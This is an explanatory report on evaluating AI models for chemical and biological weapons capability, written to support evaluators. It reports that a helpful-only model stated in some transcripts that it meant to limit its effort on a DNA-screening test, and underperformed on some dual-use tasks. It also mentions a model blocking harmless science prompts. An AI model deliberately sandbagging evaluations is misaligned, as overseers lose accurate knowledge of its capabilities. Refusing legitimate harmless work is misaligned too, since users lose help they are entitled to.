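In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied results from HarmBench, a test that models pass by refusing harmful requests. They sorted models into three bands by their overall tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models within each band. To decide how large a difference had to be to count as more than chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect.

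When the researchers matched models on a single overall score, 13 of the 398 requests stood out. Only one did when they matched models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. This suggests that the overall score had mixed several tendencies. For example, whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training.

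The comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one developer resemble each other. Stewart and colleagues add that narrower matching can hide real differences between developers, because it uses the same requests it is testing.

For capability tests, comparing two versions of the same question is more useful. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) makes this comparison for translations. An average of 31.8% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 48.3% in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. For the questions that differed, the chance of a right answer differed by about 38 percentage points.

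Unlike a translation, which is supposed to keep the task the same, a benign analogue changes the subject, so evaluators should expect at least some pairs to differ in difficulty. They can look for these pairs by testing a group of models that rarely refuse. If those models' scores on the two versions differ by about 5 points for most pairs but by 40 for one, the evaluator should inspect that pair before using it to judge a more cautious model. Averaging over all pairs can hide the problem, because a harmless version that is too easy can offset another that is too hard.

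### Matching difficulty with human results

Evaluators can also use human scores to check whether one task is harder than the other. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies of AI assistance include a group that works without AI but with ordinary tools such as web search, and the scores of such a group can be used for this comparison. If specialists scored 75 on the benign analogue and 69 on the hazardous task, the hazardous task would be about 6 points harder for them, which could explain the whole remainder in the two-by-two example.

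Human results are an imperfect way to check whether the two versions are equally hard. Law or ethics may prevent people from attempting the dangerous version, and volunteers may hold back for the same reasons as models. Tasks that are equally hard for people can also differ in difficulty for a model, for example if one requires reading a long file and the other requires recalling an obscure fact. Models that rarely refuse are a closer comparison than people, but they tend to be weaker than the model being tested and may find different things difficult.

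Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tests of people working with AI by dividing the group's score with AI by its score without it. This ratio partly adjusts for differences in difficulty between tasks. If AI help raises scores from 20 to 40 on a harmless task and from 10 to 20 on a harder one, the ratio is 2 for both. The ratio has no finite value when people score zero without AI, and the researchers treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible.

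### Measuring how similar two tasks are

Two tasks, such as a crossword and a chess puzzle, can be equally hard but need different skills. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore outline a way to score how similar a stand-in task is to its target.

Experts would rate each task on 18 features, most of them from 0 to 1 in the worked example:

- four features of the thinking involved, such as complexity and expertise
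- six fields of knowledge, including biology, chemistry and programming
- four kinds of resource, such as tools and materials
- four features of the risk, such as how easy the activity is to detect and whether its effects are reversible

A formula combines the two sets of ratings. With *w* for the weight of a feature, and *p* and *t* for its ratings on the stand-in and the target:

similarity = sum of (*w* × *p* × *t*) ÷ [sum of (*w* × *p*) × sum of (*w* × *t*)]

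Researchers would then measure results on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for results on one to predict results on the other. In the worked example, the stand-in is a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives an 88% probability that the stand-in is valid.

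These numbers only illustrate the method, as the researchers acknowledge, because the curve that turns similarity into probability is an assumption. The curve is also implausible. It gives a 68% probability of validity even at zero similarity, so it hardly distinguishes good stand-ins from bad ones.

The printed formula is also flawed, because doubling all the weights halves the similarity even though the relative importance of the features hasn't changed. Cosine similarity, the usual formula for comparing such lists, avoids this. With equal weights, it gives 0.90 for the two example tasks.

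A harmless stand-in should differ from its target in risk, so the four risk features lower the measured similarity of even an ideal one. An evaluator interested in skill could give these features zero weight, though they might be more useful for predicting which tasks a model will refuse.

The proposal's appendix also sets a much weaker standard for a valid stand-in, a correlation of only 0.25. That corresponds to about 6% of the variation, compared with the quarter mentioned earlier, and is too weak to support much confidence about a dangerous task.

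Researchers can base even a strict standard only on tasks they can safely run in both forms. They could test whether a harmless protein task predicts results on a moderately sensitive one, but they would then have to assume that the same relationship holds for a pathogen. The scoring system would help by showing how far they are extrapolating.

### How many pairs a test needs

Measuring a small gap between scores reliably requires many tasks. In the two-by-two example, the remainder was 6 points (66 minus 60). If the evaluator used 200 unrelated tasks for each version, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

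Matched pairs are more efficient because each task serves as its own control. Pairs where the model passes both versions, or fails both, show no difference. The information comes from pairs where the results differ:

difference = share that pass only the harmless version − share that pass only the hazardous version

If the model passes only the harmless version in 12% of pairs and only the hazardous version in 6%, the difference is still 6 points, and the margin of error with 200 pairs is about 6 points.

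Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, at the usual 5% significance level. They set this higher than many studies do because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting the 6-point difference to that standard would take about 640 matched pairs, or nearly 1,700 unrelated tasks for each version. Detecting a refusal effect of 40 points would take only a few dozen pairs.

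A non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equally hard, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the difference lies within limits the evaluator set in advance. If the two versions were equally hard but results still differed in 18% of pairs, the evaluator would need about 940 pairs to show that the gap was under 5 percentage points.

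Refusals further increase the number of pairs needed, because a comparison of full attempts can use only the pairs where the model tried both versions. If a model refused hazardous tasks as often as GPT-4o did when asked directly, getting 640 usable pairs would take about 1,250 in total, and the usable pairs might still not be typical.

Existing tests are much smaller when counted by distinct behaviours or requests. AgentHarm's 440 harmful tasks are variations on 110 behaviours, and the 3,300 pairs of results in *Lumen-bench* come from 11 pairs of requests. Running the same request again, or in another language, gives a better estimate for that request but little evidence about whether the result would hold for others.

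## When do these scores support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

An inability argument, which claims that a model can't do the dangerous thing, rests on four premises when its evidence comes from a benign analogue:

1. Any model that could do the hazardous task could also do the analogue.
2. The model did badly on the analogue.
3. It did badly because it lacked the skill, and not because it refused, held back, misread the wording or had faulty tools.
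4. Attackers could not get much more out of the model than the evaluators did.

If all four hold, the model can't do the hazardous task, at least in the hands of the attackers the evaluators had in mind.

Refusals break the third premise. Framing can break the first, because an analogue in unfamiliar wording may be harder than the real task, so a model could fail the analogue and still be dangerous. The second premise depends on the scoring rule, since a model can seem to do badly only because the evaluator marked its refusals as wrong. The fourth fails if a refusal bypass, fine-tuning or a better prompt would have raised the score.

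A model that fails an easier task probably can't do a harder one, but passing the easier task doesn't show whether it can.

Evaluators can also skip the harmless analogue and give the hazardous task to a helpful-only model. They then hardly need the first premise, that the two tasks are similar, but the third, that the score reflects full effort, becomes harder to defend because the model may hold back when the content is dangerous.

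### What each pair of results supports

| Benign analogue | Hazardous task | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Refused | Nothing about inability. The model has the skills the two tasks share and may be able to do both. |
| Passed | Failed with full effort | The model may lack something extra that the hazardous task needs. |
| Failed with full effort | Any result except success | The model probably can't do the hazardous task, if the analogue is no harder. |
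| Low score, effort unknown | Low score, effort unknown | Very little. The model may lack the skill or may have held back on both. |
| Refused | Refused or low | Nothing about capability. The evaluator needs another analogue or a model that refuses less. |

Cautious production models often give the first pair of results. The refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that request. The developer can still argue that the system is safe, but must then show that the safeguards withstand attack. A developer can also take precautions without proof that the model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

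A model may also pass the analogue without having the biological skill that the two tasks were supposed to share. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistical features, such as a sequence's length.

In the second row, evaluators need to check more than the model's effort. The review describes a form of *unlearning* (training that removes selected knowledge) that lowered a model's score on a set of weapons-related questions but left its general abilities largely intact. Such a model could pass the analogue, try its best on the hazardous task and fail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that an attacker may be able to recover the unlearned knowledge. If so, the fourth premise is false.

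The same paper, which proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example of a low score that supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. They argue that the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, and that science undergraduates score 60% on it. A model that scores lower than the undergraduates is therefore unlikely to match an expert at the harder laboratory work.

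Refusals could easily invalidate this reasoning. Suppose a model would answer 75% of the questions correctly if it attempted them all, but it refuses a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty. If the evaluators mark refusals as wrong, the model scores 56%, and they would rule out a capability that it may have. If they treat refusals as missing answers instead, its score lies somewhere between 56% and 81%, and they can't rule out the capability.

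### Low scores on harmless science questions

Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, shows that a low score is hard to interpret without knowing its cause. He gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 73 harmless science prompts, worded as a novice might write them. He tested Meta's Muse Spark on only 21 prompts. He counted the numbers in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes, on the theory that useful instructions contain them.

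Gemini had the highest count on 78% of the prompts. ChatGPT scored zero on more than half, which Richter reads as a sign that safeguards had removed useful detail. But the prompts deliberately did not ask for numbers, and the count ignored numbers written as words, so a clear explanation in plain language could score zero without any safeguard involved. ChatGPT also put images in 92% of its answers, and Richter found them informative enough to rank it second for usefulness. The zeros are not good evidence of hedging, and they are no evidence that ChatGPT lacked the knowledge.

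The clearest result is that Claude blocked three of the 73 prompts (4%), which were about storing protein samples and general bacterial growth. An evaluator might well choose such questions as harmless stand-ins for work with a dangerous pathogen. If the model refused them, the evaluator would learn nothing about its capability.

### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a harder case because people did the work and the models only advised them. Its tasks were harmless stand-ins for making a dangerous virus. The virus participants made carried the gene for green fluorescent protein, which let the researchers see whether the virus parts had entered the cells.

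The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had no safety classifiers but may have kept their trained refusals. This leaves some doubt about the third premise, though the most visible failures look like a lack of skill rather than refusals. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The larger problem is that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On the cell-growing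 task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

The first premise is also uncertain. The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA assembly. But participants were beginners who had to find their own protocols and got no training on the equipment, so a trained attacker might need less help. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since attackers could use better tools or newer models.

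Tests on a computer have given very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

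The obvious explanation for the contrast is hands-on skill, which a model can't easily teach in text. Someone making an inability argument could therefore claim that novices will fail in the laboratory whatever the model tells them. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, object that such reasoning creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that the need for hands-on skill doesn't stop every attacker, but not how often it would, and making explosives is different from growing a virus.

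### The biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the main biology tests.

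| Test | Content | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Hazardous | Helpful-only | 0.77 and 0.91 (notable above 0.80) |
| Virology questions with images | Dual-use | Helpful-only | 0.56 (experts averaged 0.22) |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Hazardous | Helpful-only | Workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens |
| Planning trial with five teams | Hazardous | Helpful-only | Moderate to high help, but critical gaps in every plan |
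| Designing RNA sequences | Harmless | Final | Above three quarters of 57 human participants |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | Harmless | Final | Better than a specialised protein model |
| Plant-disease exercise | Harmless | Final | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams |

The first three tests concern known weapons, and the other four are relevant to new ones. Anthropic ran the three harmless tests on the final model because it judged these tests unlikely to trigger refusals.

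For known weapons, Anthropic treated the model as capable and did not argue otherwise. Two of the scores show why a developer should be careful about claiming that a model lacks a capability. On the first virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 mark and the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points, and did not regard the drop as a loss of skill. A model that was hedging might skip the same steps.

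The DNA screening score was low, at 2 pathogens out of 10, but this was the test in which the helpful-only model wrote, in a few transcripts, that it meant to limit its effort. Evaluators could not use the score to argue that the model lacks the capability without first showing that it had tried.

The argument Anthropic did make concerns new weapons, and the plant-disease exercise is the strongest piece of evidence against it. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team had to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus that resists one kind of treatment. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, independent experts rated two generalist teams above all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated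 that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all the teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with no remaining advantage. The result would also be unsurprising if the specialists were still slightly better but had bad luck. And because every team used the model, nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

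### Whether harmless tasks settle the question

Models are unlikely to hold back on harmless tasks, so Anthropic could test the final model on them directly. It describes the RNA and virus-shell tests as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, meaning that someone designing a new biological agent would need these skills, among others. The first premise requires a necessary skill. If Mythos 5 had failed these tests, the failures would have been good evidence of inability.

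The model did well on the harmless tasks, so its scores can't support the claim that it lacks the dangerous capability. They also can't establish that it has the capability, because that would assume that skill in protecting rice or predicting virus shells carries over to building a weapon. Weapon development also involves obtaining materials, production and delivery. In the planning trial, the model's help was weakest on obtaining materials and production.

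Expert red teaming addresses part of this objection. Specialists used the helpful-only version on steps of weapon development itself, so they did not have to assume that skill carries over from a harmless task. Several reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. They also found that it rarely had ideas that reviewers thought were new and that its strategic judgement was poor. Anthropic considers these two weaknesses the main reasons for placing it below the threshold.

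The inability claim for new weapons depends on whether those two weaknesses are real. The lack of new ideas also appeared in the plant-disease exercise, where the model had no obvious reason to hold back, and this is the best evidence that it is more than reluctance. However, the chemistry experts wrote that the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting". This suggests that a skilled user could get more from the model, which weakens the fourth premise.

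The evidence on judgement is harder to interpret. An outside red team observed that the model often noticed flaws in a request and carried it out anyway, instead of advising the user to reconsider. This would be a failure of judgement in ordinary scientific work, but in weapons work a model that was reluctant to help might do the same to let a bad plan fail. Anthropic's transcript review found few signs of such motives, though it covered only what the model wrote.

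Anthropic gives two more general reasons. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific results from a model still takes expertise in both the science and the use of language models. The second reason applies better to a lone amateur than to the well-resourced teams the threshold is about, because those teams could recruit people with that expertise.

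Red teaming also has limits. Experts rated some of their own attack plans for feasibility, and Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs worked. The chemistry trial compared seven chemists using the model with only three using the internet alone.

Together, the tests support the claim that skilled evaluators, with the prompts and tools they had, did not get Mythos 5 to replace world-class experts in most of the work. They do not establish that the model is unable to do so. Anthropic similarly concludes that the model is near the threshold and that such replacement may already be possible in a few areas.

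### What readers need to know about a test

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 80% on harmless questions and 35% on hazardous ones, and that it had set 40% in advance as the level of concern. The model appears to be safely below the line. A fuller report might read as follows:

- **Model:** a helpful-only version, saved a month before release.
- **Safeguards:** all filters off, with no attempt to get past remaining refusals.
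- **Harmless set:** 200 questions, none refused, 160 correct.
- **Hazardous set:** 200 questions, 12 refused, 9 hedged, 70 correct.
- **Scoring:** refused and hedged answers count as wrong.

The last two lines change the conclusion. If the model could have answered all 21 refused and hedged questions correctly, its score would be 91 out of 200, or about 46%. The possible range includes the 40% threshold, so the developer hasn't shown that the model is below it.

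In the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask for most of this information. They want reports to identify the version tested and whether it matches the one released, and to list the active safeguards. If refusals affected the test, the report should disclose how much, for instance by giving the number of questions refused. It should also explain the scoring and give results under other conditions, such as with different safeguards.

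Ideally, developers would test a model both with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that an OpenAI model scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had damaged its skills.

The scoring rule can hide a difference in capability even when no model refuses. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a virology test where the model picked one answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers required all the correct answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

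Reed and colleagues compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which did not exist when the reports came out. None fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities or stated what result would prove its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could help with such weapons but disclosed nothing about its methods.

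Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 is much more informative because it gives the version used for each group of tests and the score Anthropic would consider notable. However, it is not fully clear which version was used in the plant-disease exercise. One passage says it was the final model, but another lists the exercise among tests run by people, in which participants "generally" used the helpful-only version. The report also describes the helpful-only version as considering refusal or underperforming on "a small fraction" of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, where a count for each test would be more useful.

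### From spurious failures to official guidance

In March 2024, before evaluators had standards for reporting refusals, the evaluation organisation METR published guidelines that separate *spurious* failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and can easily be fixed across all tasks. METR's examples include refusals on ethical grounds, a software bug that cuts off the instructions, and "laziness", in which a model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea counts as a real failure.

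Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator who finds a spurious failure can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success gives the highest score the model could have earned, which suits an argument that the model lacks a capability, because any error makes the model look more dangerous. The evaluator must also read every run that fell short and record why, so that an outsider can check whether an apparent lack of skill was really a refusal. If removing or repeating runs makes the total score much lower, METR treats this as a sign that someone is gaming the test.

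METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. It expected a small amount of fine-tuning to remove ethical refusals, which now looks optimistic because some reluctance survived in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, in a form that is harder to spot than a refusal.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the EU and the United States. It advises that evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may need to change their prompts to reduce refusals, and that they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It adds that they may also need to refine the scoring rules for open-ended answers after seeing early results, but should apply the same rules to all the models they compare.

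When a test compares harmless and hazardous questions, evaluators should make the same changes to both sets. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results, including when a low score is enough to rule out a capability.

It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. Following the draft is voluntary.

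The EU's code of practice has more requirements, but the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers with the most advanced models. These developers must always assess chemical and biological threats, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

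An appendix to the safety chapter also requires evaluations to have external validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as whether test results carry over to real conditions. A developer using a benign analogue would have to give reasons for thinking that performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one, not just show that the model didn't refuse.
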